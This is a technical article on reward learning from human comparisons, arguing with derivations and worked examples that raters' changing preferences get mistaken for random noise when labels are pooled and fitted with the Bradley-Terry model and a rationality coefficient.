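# How Preference Drift Is Mistaken for Rater Noise in Reward Learning

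## Comparisons, noise and the rationality coefficient

Reward learning trains a machine towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the machine's outputs and pick the better one in each pair. Developers then statistically fit a scoring function to these picks and train the machine to score highly on it. Chatbot developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method assumes that the people making the comparisons wanted the same thing throughout.

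A rater might prefer long chatbot answers with the background filled in when she starts comparing them in spring, and short ones by autumn, several thousand comparisons later. She is careful throughout, and when the same pair comes up twice in an afternoon, she almost always picks the same answer. The developer pools all her labels without their dates and fits one scoring function to them. Because long answers sometimes beat short ones and sometimes lose to them on similar questions, the fit comes out as it would for a rater who had paid little attention.

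### How choices become scores

A comparison is a label that records which of two responses a rater prefers. The rating format varies. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows that Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle for its early Claude models, while the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena allowed ties. He reports that almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

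It ends with a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, written r. The link between the list and the number is a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the log-odds of preferring A to B (the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B) equal the difference between their scores. Researchers often multiply that difference by a further number, the rationality coefficient β:

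P(A over B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives one half at zero and approaches one as x grows.

Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1. With β = 0 the gap has no effect, and the rater picks A 50% of the time. She picks A 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. If she answers the same question twice, independently, her two answers match 50% of the time with β = 0, 61% with β = 1 and 91% with β = 3. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the response with the higher reward approaches 100%, which is why Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe β as a measure of how good an optimiser the person is.

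*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of choice that leads to this formula. Each option has a true value to the rater, but she perceives that value with a random error and picks whichever option looks best at that moment. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to β times its value. This is the Boltzmann model, and it covers a choice among any number of options. With only two, the chance of picking A is e^(βr(A)) divided by the sum of e^(βr(A)) and e^(βr(B)), and dividing top and bottom by e^(βr(A)) gives the logistic formula above. Multiplying the values by β has the same effect on choices as dividing the errors by β, so 1/β is the size of the rater's perceptual error, measured in units of reward.

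Thurstone's 1927 error model uses the normal curve and gives results similar to the Boltzmann model's. Paul Christiano and colleagues departed further from the Boltzmann model in their 2017 experiments, an early success of the method, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, people choose the better option only 95% of the time even when the reward gap is enormous, whereas under the Boltzmann model mistakes occur mostly on close calls and approach zero as the gap widens.

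Chatbot data provide a little evidence of that clustering. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like answers that draw on their personal history. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. Where they had first called one answer "much" better, they chose the same answer in 34 of 46 cases. Where they had called it "slightly" better, they did so in 17 of 29. The samples are small, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

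### Why β means nothing until the reward has a scale

To fit the model, software searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The choices depend on β and r only through the product β[r(A) − r(B)]. Triple β and divide every reward by three, and every probability stays exactly where it was. A gap of 1 with β = 3 and a gap of 3 with β = 1 both give 95%. No quantity of comparisons can favour one description over the other, because they predict the same comparisons. (Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing either, so the zero point is as arbitrary as the unit.)

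Estimating β therefore requires constraining the reward first. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tailor a model to one user. They treat the user's reward as a weighted mix of known scores, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This fixes the reward's scale, so they can estimate a temperature, 1/β, alongside the weights. Ghosal and colleagues tell people which reward to aim for, then fit β to their choices with the reward held at its known values.

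Developers of language models mostly set the rationality coefficient β to 1, usually by leaving it out of the equation, as Lambert's lecture and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* both do. When β does appear, it is normally a fixed parameter that represents the overall noisiness of the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

Setting β to 1 is, on its own, only a choice of unit, not an assumption that raters are moderately reliable. It puts the reward margin, the difference between two scores, in log-odds. A margin of 1 means that the rater picks the better response 73% of the time, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Consistent raters produce larger margins than erratic ones, so the rewards themselves contain the information about consistency that β would have carried.

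Two values of β can be meaningfully compared only if the two batches of comparisons share the same underlying reward. In that case, the log-odds for each pair in one batch are a fixed multiple of the log-odds for that pair in the other, and the multiple is the ratio of the two coefficients. The spring and autumn labels don't meet this condition, because the log-odds for a pair that differs in length change sign between the seasons, and multiplying by a positive ratio cannot change the sign.

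The problem gets worse if β can differ between pairs of responses, as it would if raters gave some pairs more attention than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that if raters may also lean by default towards one answer in a pair, every assignment of rewards fits any set of observed choice probabilities perfectly, because the leanings can account for whatever the rewards don't. Without these leanings, rewards can still fit exactly as long as they rank each pair in the direction most labels point, because each pair's attention multiplier can be set to the observed log-odds divided by the reward gap. The choice data then don't determine the sizes of the gaps.

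A similar problem arises in economists' surveys of consumer choice. Some respondents are affected less than others by factors that the survey leaves out, so their choices follow the listed factors more closely and all their fitted coefficients are larger. Hess and Train (2017) argue that the data do not identify this difference in scale separately from the other ways in which people's coefficients differ, although many published papers claim to have measured it.

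### Noise, drift and disagreement

The reward r_t(A) is what response A is worth to the rater at time t. Rater noise is variation in her labels while r_t stays the same, and it comes from a finite β. Preference drift is a change in r_t itself, gradual or sudden. Repeating a question immediately and again some months later can distinguish the two. A noisy rater with fixed preferences contradicts herself about as often after a minute as after half a year. The rater whose preference changed from long answers to short ones agrees with herself after a minute but contradicts herself after half a year. Most real raters show both noise and drift, and the sign of drift is that reversals become more frequent as the interval grows.

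Psychologists who study gambling choices built the same distinction into their experiments. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, count it as a true change of preference when a person changes how she evaluates, weighs or combines the information. They count misreading the question, misremembering it, making arithmetic mistakes and pressing the wrong button as errors. Their design presents each choice at least twice within a short session, mixed in with similar questions, and repeats the session on other days. They treat reversals within a session as error but allow true preferences to differ between sessions. They call the within-session rule a simplifying assumption. A person can change her mind during a session, or repeat her earlier answer because she remembers it. Mixing the repeats with other questions is meant to limit the second risk.

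Across all 75 repeated pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side 68% of the time. They had three days to change their minds, and nobody asked them about the same pair twice on the same day. Without that immediate repeat, the 32% of reversals could be noise, drift or any mixture of the two.

The test classifies labels by how they behave, whatever the cause. A tired rater who clicks at random adds noise, but one who starts to favour short answers because they take less reading will favour them again a minute later, so the test counts her preference as having drifted for as long as the tiredness lasts. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked some 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which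 could reflect either mental fatigue or a view that was settling with practice. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the change if the view was settling and ignore it if the participants were tired. Deciding which changes to respect is a separate judgement that comes after establishing whether anything changed.

Disagreement between people is also a separate matter, because two raters can each be consistent, today and next year, and still choose differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from richer families. These customers mark down answers about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. They outvote the poorer students who need those answers, even though nobody's preferences have wavered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),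 a textbook-style survey, gives an example closer to the spring and autumn rater, in which one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too wordy. It lists annotator drift as a separate problem, to be caught by periodic audits.

Developers often quote agreement between raters as a measure of label quality, but agreement rates don't separate rater error from differences in preference. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers comparing summaries agreed 73% of the time, and that screened labellers on an instruction-following task agreed 72.6% of the time. Raters with identical preferences would agree 73% of the time if each picked the better response about 84% of the time, since two such raters agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Raters who never make mistakes would also agree 73% of the time if their preferences differed on about a quarter of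 the pairs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. When a developer merges everyone's labels, the rater's identity is hidden context. So is the month, if preferences vary by month and the fit ignores the date. They even represent noise this way, as a random draw that only the rater observes. In the reward model's training data, all of these appear as pairs with conflicting labels.

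### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has two stages after the labels come in, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lays them out: developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then fine-tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the second stage they usually add a penalty for departing from the reference policy, which is the language model as it stood before reward training. The quantity they maximise is

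average reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over responses the trained model produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable training has made the response. The KL coefficient λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Many papers also write this weight as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. The penalty is there because a reward model is unreliable on responses unlike those it was fitted on, and unrestrained training tends to find such responses. Because training weighs gains in reward against the penalty, the size of the reward margins matters as well as their order.

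Comparisons accumulate over time, and some projects keep collecting them during training. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data, worth about $500,000, as a series of batches in which the goals and methods narrow early on and much of the early work is thrown away. He also says that preferences drift during and after labelling. Yet *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) notes that most pipelines train a single reward model on the aggregated data. Pooling means fitting one reward to comparisons from different dates without using the dates.

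Suppose a developer pools a year of comparisons and finds small reward margins, or fixes the scale of the reward and finds a low β. Careless raters would produce that result, and so would careful raters who changed their minds. Can the developer find out which it was, and what goes wrong in the trained model if the developer mistakes drift for noise?

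## Why pooled comparisons look less consistent than the rater was

A single pair of responses is enough to show how a change of mind turns into apparent carelessness. Let A be the long answer and B the short one, and suppose the rater compares them many times over a year, with other questions in between. Write Δ_t for the reward gap at date t, which is r_t(A) − r_t(B), and w_t for the share of her labels that come from that date. On that date she picks A with probability σ(βΔ_t). A developer who ignores the dates sees only the overall share of labels that favour A, and with many labels that share settles at the average

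p̄ = Σ_t w_t σ(βΔ_t)

A Bradley-Terry fit with the rationality coefficient set to 1 has one number to estimate here, the margin m between the two scores. The fit maximises the average log-probability per label, p̄ ln σ(m) + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − σ(m)), whose slope with respect to m is p̄ − σ(m). The slope reaches zero when σ(m) equals p̄, so the fitted margin is the log-odds of the pooled win rate:

m = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

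Pooling therefore averages the probabilities and then converts the average to log-odds. Because σ is nonlinear, this differs from averaging the gaps.

### A preference that flips once

With β = 1, suppose the rater prefers the long answer, A, for the first 80% of the labels, so the gap is +2. Her preference then flips, and the gap is −2 for the last 20%. Since σ(2) = 0.88, she follows her current preference 88% of the time both before and after the flip. With 1,000 labels, about 705 of the first 800 favour A, and about 24 of the last 200 do. The pooled win rate for A is therefore 0.73, and its log-odds are 0.99.

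The fitted margin is half the size of the gap that held on every date. It is also smaller than the average gap over the year, which is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Because the margin is positive, the reward model still favours the long answer, which the rater no longer prefers.

Two of these labels drawn at random agree 60% of the time, but two from the same date agree 79% of the time. A rater who never changed her mind but recorded the wrong answer on a random fifth of her labels would produce the same win rate. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes an annotator model with this kind of error.

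A more careful rater would hardly improve the fit. With β = 3 she would follow her current preference 99.8% of the time, and the log-odds on each date would have magnitude 6 instead of 2. The pooled win rate would rise only to 0.80 and the fitted margin to 1.38. A rater who never made a mistake would give A exactly 80% of the labels, for a margin of ln 4, or 1.39. The 80/20 split of the calendar caps the margin at that value, however consistent the rater is.

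The flip is hypothetical, and real preferences may move much less. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that Chatbot Arena voters increasingly called both answers bad, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat through 2024.

### Pooling never makes labels more predictable

The loss of consistency in the example doesn't depend on the numbers. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a label is. A label that goes to A with probability p has entropy

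H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. The second derivative of H is −1/(p(1 − p) ln 2), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. The graph of H therefore bends downwards everywhere, which is what mathematicians mean by a concave function. Jensen's inequality says that a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. Writing p_t for σ(βΔ_t), the chance that A wins at date t, this gives

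H(Σ_t w_t p_t) ≥ Σ_t w_t H(p_t)

The left side is the entropy of the pooled labels, and the right side is the average of the entropies calculated separately for each date. The two are equal only if A's chance of winning is the same at every date. The proof doesn't assume the logistic formula or any particular pattern of drift, so it covers sudden flips, gradual shifts and seasonal changes in preference.

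However, this compares the pool only with the *average* date. If the rater spent one month unable to choose between the two answers, her labels from that month would have an entropy of 1 bit, and the pooled labels could well be more predictable than those.

In the running example each date has an entropy of 0.53 bits and the pool has 0.84. The difference of 0.32 bits (after rounding) is what the date tells about the label, a quantity that information theorists call mutual information. It also equals a weighted sum of KL divergences:

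H(p̄) − Σ_t w_t H(p_t) = Σ_t w_t KL(p_t ‖ p̄)

Each term is the extra log loss, in bits per label, from predicting that date's labels with the pooled win rate instead of the rate that held at the time. The extra loss is 0.10 bits per label before the flip but rises to 1.18 bits afterwards, because the pooled rate favors A while the rater mostly picks B. The last fifth of the labels accounts for three-quarters of the total.

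The inequality also limits the fitted margin. A label's entropy falls as the absolute value of its log-odds grows, so the fitted margin can't be larger in absolute value than that of a steady rater whose label entropy equals the average across dates. In the example, that rater's margin would be 2.

### A preference that wanders

Preferences may also move a little at a time in both directions. Suppose the gap wanders around a mean μ with standard deviation s, and that the gaps, taken over all the labels, follow the normal curve. The average of the logistic function over a normal distribution has no exact formula. Statisticians get around this by swapping the logistic curve for Φ, the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape after a change of scale:

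σ(x) ≈ Φ(cx), with c = 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.588

Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal error ε falls below u. If Z is another standard normal quantity, so that the gap is μ + sZ, the rater picks A when ε is less than cβμ + cβsZ. Moving the Z term across, she picks A when ε − cβsZ is less than cβμ. The quantity on the left is normal with variance 1 + c²β²s², so the pooled win rate is Φ(cβμ/√(1 + c²β²s²)). Turning Φ back into σ gives the fitted margin:

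m ≈ βμ / √(1 + 0.35β²s²)

The 1 under the root is the variance of the rater's momentary error, and the other term is the variance of her drift, in the same units. Without the dates, the two variances add up as if they came from one source of randomness.

With β = 1, μ = 2 and s = 2, the formula gives a margin of about 1.3. The margin rises to about 1.7 if the gap wanders less (s = 1) and falls to about 0.8 if it wanders more (s = 4). As β grows, the formula levels off at 1.7μ/s, so wandering limits the margin however careful the rater is.

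The formula comes from the study of repeated yes-or-no measurements, such as whether a patient has a symptom at each visit. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern, 2016) traces such shrinkage factors to Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988) and later work by Neuhaus and colleagues, and stresses that the factors are only approximate. The value of c used here is from *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (Matthews and Badi, 2014).

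Matthews and Badi considered clinical trials in which researchers assign patients to a treatment at random, then fit a logistic regression that leaves out a characteristic affecting recovery, such as the severity of the illness. Randomisation balances severity between the two groups, which would keep the estimated treatment effect unbiased in an ordinary linear regression. In a logistic regression, the estimate still shrinks towards zero, however many patients take part.

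Their simplest case has the same form as the drifting pair, with the treatment effect in place of the mean gap and the omitted characteristics in place of the drift. They checked the formula on simulated samples of two million, with a true coefficient of 1.5. When the omitted characteristics had a variance of 0.75, the fit gave 1.31 and the formula 1.34. When the variance was 12, the fit gave 0.62 and the formula 0.66. The formula slightly understates the shrinkage in these cases, and also for the wandering rater. For μ = 2 and s = 2, averaging the logistic curve numerically gives a margin of 1.24, while the formula gives 1.3.

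The formula is less accurate for a sudden flip, because the gap then takes only two values, which a bell curve fits poorly. In the 80/20 example, the gap has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 2.56. The formula gives 0.87, but the true fitted margin is 0.99.

The textbook chapter *Dichotomous or binary responses* analyses a trial in which this effect is large. The trial compared two drugs for a toenail infection in 294 patients, with up to seven visits each. Some patients were far more prone to the symptom than others throughout the trial, and the chapter estimates the variance of these differences at 16 on the log-odds scale. Among patients taking itraconazole, the odds of having the symptom fell by 32% a month for a given patient but by only 16% a month for the group as a whole. In log-odds, the monthly fall is 0.39 for a patient and about 0.17 for the group, compared with the 0.15 that the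 formula predicts for the group. The omitted variation here is between patients rather than between dates, but it enters the calculation in the same way.

Small variation does little harm. Sribney's *Comparing RE and PA models*, a note for Stata users, gives an example of five imaginary people whose log-odds of being employed differ by at most 0.4. Marriage raises each person's log-odds by 0.6, and averaging the five people's probabilities gives an effect of 0.5972. A preference that varied by a similar amount would have no visible effect on the fitted margin.

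Omitted variation also shrinks coefficients when people choose among more than two options. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, simulated friendship choices in a network of 50 people, then fitted the model without one influence on those choices that was unrelated to everything else. Across 107 simulated networks, the remaining coefficients shrank by about 23%. The formula above would give 14% for omitted variation of that size, but it applies to a choice between two options, and each person in the simulation had 50. Their method also estimates how often people get the chance to change a friendship, and that estimate rose by 43% when the influence was left out.

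### Smaller than the average gap, but not always

Pooling pulls the fitted margin below the average gap in two common situations, though not always. The result does not depend on the normal approximation in either case.

If the gap keeps its sign, the rater prefers the same response all year and only the strength of the preference changes. The logistic curve is concave above zero, so the average of the probabilities is at most the probability at the average gap. *Dichotomous or binary responses* has a numerical check of this. The average of σ(1) and σ(2) is 0.806, and σ(1.5) is 0.818. A preference that strengthened from 1 to 2 halfway through the year would have a fitted margin of 1.42 instead of the average, 1.5. The same argument applies to gaps below zero with A and B swapped.

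The other situation is symmetric drift, in which the gap spends as much time at μ + e as at μ − e, for every distance e. It may change sign along the way. With β = 1, the two probabilities add up to

σ(μ + e) + σ(μ − e) = 1 + sinh μ / (cosh μ + cosh e)

For positive μ, the sum falls as the drift widens, because cosh e grows with e, but it stays above 1. The pooled win rate therefore lies between one half and σ(μ), and the fitted margin between zero and μ. A rater who was indifferent for half the year and had a gap of 4 for the other half would have an average gap of 2 but a fitted margin of 1.05.

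Lopsided drift can break the pattern. Suppose the gap is +1 in 90% of the labels and −10 in the remaining 10%. The average gap is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so over the year B was worth slightly more than A. A almost never wins when the gap is −10, so its pooled win rate is about 0.9 × 0.731 ≈ 0.66. The fitted margin is therefore +0.65, which has the opposite sign to the average gap and is more than six times its size. The normal-drift formula gives a margin of −0.05.

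A label records which response won but not by how much. At a gap of −10 the rater picks A about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at −5 about once in 150, so A would lose all or nearly all of a hundred comparisons at either gap. However strongly the rater feels during the last tenth of the labels, those labels can lower A's overall win rate by at most about ten percentage points. If the gap in that tenth were −1 instead of −10, the average gap would rise from −0.1 to +0.8, but the fitted margin would rise only from 0.65 to 0.78.

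Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under hidden context, such as an unrecorded date, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by how often each one wins on average against the others. This voting rule, known as the Borda count, can disagree with the ranking by average utility. In their model, the person makes no mistakes once the hidden context is fixed. Such a rater would give A 90% of the labels in the lopsided example, and the fitted margin would be ln 9, or 2.2. They also show that ordinary least-squares regression on numerical utilities would recover the average, so a rater who could report her gaps as numbers would have given the developer −0.1. That average may not be the right target, since a developer who wants to serve the rater as she is now would want −10.

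A weaker claim about shrinkage always holds. The fitted margin is never larger in size than β times the average absolute gap. Replacing each gap with its absolute value can only raise A's probability of winning. All the gaps are then zero or above, where the logistic curve is concave, so the fitted margin is at most β times their average. Swapping A and B gives the same limit on the negative side. In the lopsided example, the average absolute gap is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 and the fitted margin is 0.65. In the 80/20 example, the average absolute gap is 2 and the fitted margin is 0.99. Whether the margin also shrinks below the signed average depends on the shape of the drift.

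When the data include several pairs, it also matters when the rater saw each one. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) points out that omitted variation shrinks logit coefficients predictably only if it is independent of the variables in the model. For instance, a taste for risk may lead people both to drink and to smoke, and a regression of smoking on drinking that omits this taste can err in either direction. Comparisons gathered over a year could have the same problem if the later batches consisted mostly of long answers paired with short ones, since the date would then be correlated with the kind of pair as well as with the rater's preference.

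## How drift lowers the fitted coefficient or shrinks the reward margins

A reward model has to fit every comparison in the data with a single set of scores for many responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, so the pooled win rates affect all of the model's scores in the same way they affected the margin for one pair.

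In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suppose that raters' judgements depend on their state, such as strain from reading distressing material. They write the pooled signal for a full reward model as the average of the Bradley-Terry probabilities over those states. Replacing states with dates gives the average from the single-pair case, applied to every pair. They argue that state effects which are independent and centred on a stable preference act like label noise, which tends to weaken as more labels are averaged. More labels would not restore the margins, though, because symmetric drift pulls the pooled win rate itself towards one half. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan but does not measure how far raters' states change their choices.

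Where the lost consistency turns up depends on how the developer sets β. A linear reward shows this most clearly.

### A preference that turns through a right angle

In a linear reward model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose there are two features, the amount of background in an answer and the warmth of its tone. The rater's weights form a vector whose direction gives her priorities and whose length gives the size of her margins in log-odds. She cares only about background for the first half of the labels and only about tone for the second half, so the vector turns 90°. Suppose also that the differences between paired responses on the two features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

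Suppose at first that the rater is perfectly consistent and always picks the response with more of whatever she currently values. A fixed arrow at an angle of a degrees from hers disagrees with her on a share a/180 of random comparisons. The arrow halfway between her two priorities is 45° from each, so it contradicts 25% of her labels. Tilting it towards one priority doesn't help, because an arrow 30° from one is 60° from the other and the average stays at 45°. Arrows outside the quarter-turn between the priorities do worse. So a fixed linear reward can match at most 75% of her labels, even though she never made a mistake.

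By symmetry, the logistic fit settles on the halfway direction. Write u for the difference between two responses along that direction and v for the difference at right angles to it. When |u| is larger than |v|, her old and new priorities favour the same response, and she always picks the one with the higher u. When |v| is larger, the priorities favour different responses and her labels split evenly. Averaged over v, she picks the response with the higher u with probability

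½ + ½ P(|v| < |u|) = Φ(|u|)

A rater with a fixed taste for an even mix of background and tone, and a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, would do the same. The best-fitting logistic curve is close to σ(1.70u), so the fitted arrow has a length of 1.70, whereas the drifting rater's true arrow is infinitely long on both dates.

For a noisy rater with small margins the loss is easier to calculate. Near zero, σ(x) is approximately ½ + x/4, a straight line, so averaging the probabilities amounts to averaging the arrows. The average of two perpendicular arrows of equal length is 1/√2, or about 0.71, as long as either. The shrinkage is worse with larger margins, where the logistic curve bends:

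- A true length of 1 gives a fitted length of about 0.64.
- A true length of 2 gives about 1.06, or 53%.
- Beyond that the fitted length creeps up towards its ceiling of 1.70.

A method for raters who differ from one another separates these two losses. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each labeller her own linear weights and assumes that she decides faster when her preference is stronger. Under that assumption, choices and response times together recover the average of the weights, while choices alone give a distorted estimate. If the method worked as well for one rater whose weights changed between dates, it would remove the distortion caused by the bend in the logistic curve. The arrow would still be 0.71 of its proper length, because averaging two perpendicular arrows of equal length gives one that short.

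### Three ways of setting β

Take the noisy rater whose arrow has length 2, and compare her with a rater of the same consistency whose preferences stay put.

| How the developer sets β | Steady rater | Rater whose arrow turned 90° |
|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 1 | β = 1, reward length 2 | β = 1, reward length 1.06 |
| Reward length fixed at 1, β fitted to the same labels | β = 2, reward length 1 | β = 1.06, reward length 1 |
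| β measured separately on an assigned reward, then held | β = 2, reward length 1 | β = 2, reward length 0.53 |

In every row, the product of β and the reward length is 2 for the steady rater and 1.06 for the other. The labels determine only that product.

Language-model developers mostly fix β at 1, so any reduction caused by drift appears entirely in the reward margins. Roboticists have more often fixed the size of the reward and let β vary. For example, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) restricts the reward weights to vectors of length 1 and estimates β together with their direction.

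Bobu and colleagues' robot arm carries cups from a shelf to a table and considers three features of a movement: efficiency, closeness to the table, and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup low, the robot inferred the right weights and the highest available β. A real person's less tidy demonstration of the same goal led to the right weights and a somewhat lower β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which none of the three features measures. The inferred β fell to the lowest available values, and the probability spread almost evenly over all the weights, even though the demonstrator had made no mistakes. A fixed reward has the same problem with drift because it has no feature for the date.

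*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann model by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount, and shows that β falls as this shortfall grows. The perfectly consistent rater has no shortfall against the preferences she held at the time of each choice, but she has a positive one against any single reward for the whole period. Her fitted β is therefore finite, and it can be low even for a careful rater.

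Crowdsourcing researchers estimate a separate β for each worker and treat a low value as a fault in the worker. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit rewards and workers' coefficients to the same comparisons, rescaling the rewards to a standard size after every round. Their β is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for a random spammer and −1 for an adversary. In each round, they set a worker's β in proportion to the sum, over her labels, of the chosen item's reward minus the rejected item's reward. If a worker agrees with the crowd for the first half of her labels and then changes her mind completely, the two halves roughly cancel and her β is near 0. If she changes after the first fifth, her β turns negative and she looks like an adversary.

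Their test data don't expose this problem. In one dataset, 4,091 workers judged which of two people in photographs was older, and in the other, workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. Unlike preferences between chatbot answers, both tasks have a reference answer, so a worker who keeps departing from it probably is unreliable. Modelling the workers raised accuracy from 79.01% to 79.21% on the faces and from 68.04% to 69.59% on the passages. The gain was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce.

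Changing the noise model doesn't avoid the problem. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a quality q, the probability that she follows the Bradley-Terry model rather than picking at random. Suppose other raters' labels have established a very large gap between two responses, and a rater who makes no errors agrees with them on her first 80% of labels and then reverses her preference. Random picks would match the other raters half the time, so q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.8, which gives her an estimated quality of 0.6 and means the model treats 40% of her choices as random.

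### Measuring β on an assigned reward

Ghosal and colleagues assign a person a reward, fit β to her choices under it, then hold β fixed while inferring a reward they don't know.

The experiments used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, on which an agent travels to a goal in one corner. Each reward gives a value to each of four colours and is scaled to length 1. The simulations calibrated β on four rewards, with five pieces of feedback each, then used five more pieces to infer a new reward. The score was regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that the agent loses by pursuing the inferred reward instead of the true one. The simulations covered comparisons, demonstrations, and "e-stops", in which the person halts the agent partway.

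When simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, using the fitted β worked about as well as using the true value, and clearly better than using a default of 1 when the people were noisy. Overestimating β made inference much worse, but underestimating it left regret almost unchanged, so Ghosal and colleagues advise developers without an accurate estimate to err on the low side.

They also simulated people with systematic biases, whose behaviour no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who attend mostly to the extremes of an experience, but not with people who misjudge how likely good and bad outcomes are. When the demonstrators were both short-sighted and drawn to extremes, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between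 the last two may be noise.

Seven people then took part in a user study. For each of five rewards, displayed on the screen, they gave five demonstrations and five comparisons. Demonstrations were deliberately hard because the agent moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was largest when the system could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34). People had unlimited time to compare two paths and could see how long each spent on every colour, so they answered almost perfectly and fitting β had little to correct. The study is small, and its evidence for fitting β is weakest for comparisons, the kind of feedback chatbot developers mostly collect.

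The method is also hard to apply to other tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues call calibration on a known reward infeasible for most tasks. A developer could ask raters to judge chatbot answers by a stated rule for an hour, but that would measure how well they follow a fixed rule and would miss changes in their own preferences.

### Whether a low β is still the safe error

Drift lowers a β fitted to pooled labels. Ghosal and colleagues found that a low β does little harm, but their results don't show that drift is harmless, because every simulation and every session of the user study had one true reward that stayed fixed while the feedback came in.

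Their first proposition is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the developer assumes. The proof relies on the true reward ranking every chosen option at least as high as the alternatives. After a quarter-turn, the rater's current reward fails that condition on half of her labels from before the turn, which is 25% of all her labels. Their third proposition is that each choice that is a mistake under the true reward lowers that reward's likelihood exponentially as the assumed β rises. So the old labels that conflict with the careful rater's current reward count against it as if they were mistakes.

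When a rater's preferences drift, calibrating β in a separate session leads the developer to overestimate the consistency of her pooled labels, which is the more dangerous error. For the rater in the table, the separate session gives β = 2, which describes her correctly, but her pooled labels are only as consistent as those of a steady rater with β = 1.06. A reward that is free to shrink can absorb the difference, but Ghosal and colleagues fix its length at 1. A model with β = 2 and the halfway reward predicts that she will pick the higher-scoring response 78% of the time, but she does so about 68% of the time.

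A lower β would make the inference more cautious, but it would not make it favour the new preference. Suppose the developer has ten labels from the rater who preferred long answers for the first 80% of the year, seven for the long answer and three for the short one. The developer considers only two rewards, the old one, in which the long answer leads by 2, and the current one, in which it trails by 2. The odds in favour of the old reward are e^(8β), which is about 26 billion to 1 with β = 3 and about 3,000 to 1 with β = 1. With β = 0.1 they drop to 2.2 to 1, a sensible level of doubt. But the old reward is still favoured, and adding labels in the same proportions would make the inference overconfident again.

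Regret also doesn't capture some of the damage from underestimating β. When Ghosal and colleagues measured the squared error of the inferred reward instead, underestimating β did make the results worse. An agent looking for the best path needs only the relative values of the tiles, so it can do well with a reward of the wrong scale, but the scale matters under RLHF's KL penalty.

### Uneven compression

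Drift rarely shrinks every margin by the same factor, because some preferences change more than others. If it did, the developer could undo the effect by multiplying all the rewards by one number, which is what changing β does.

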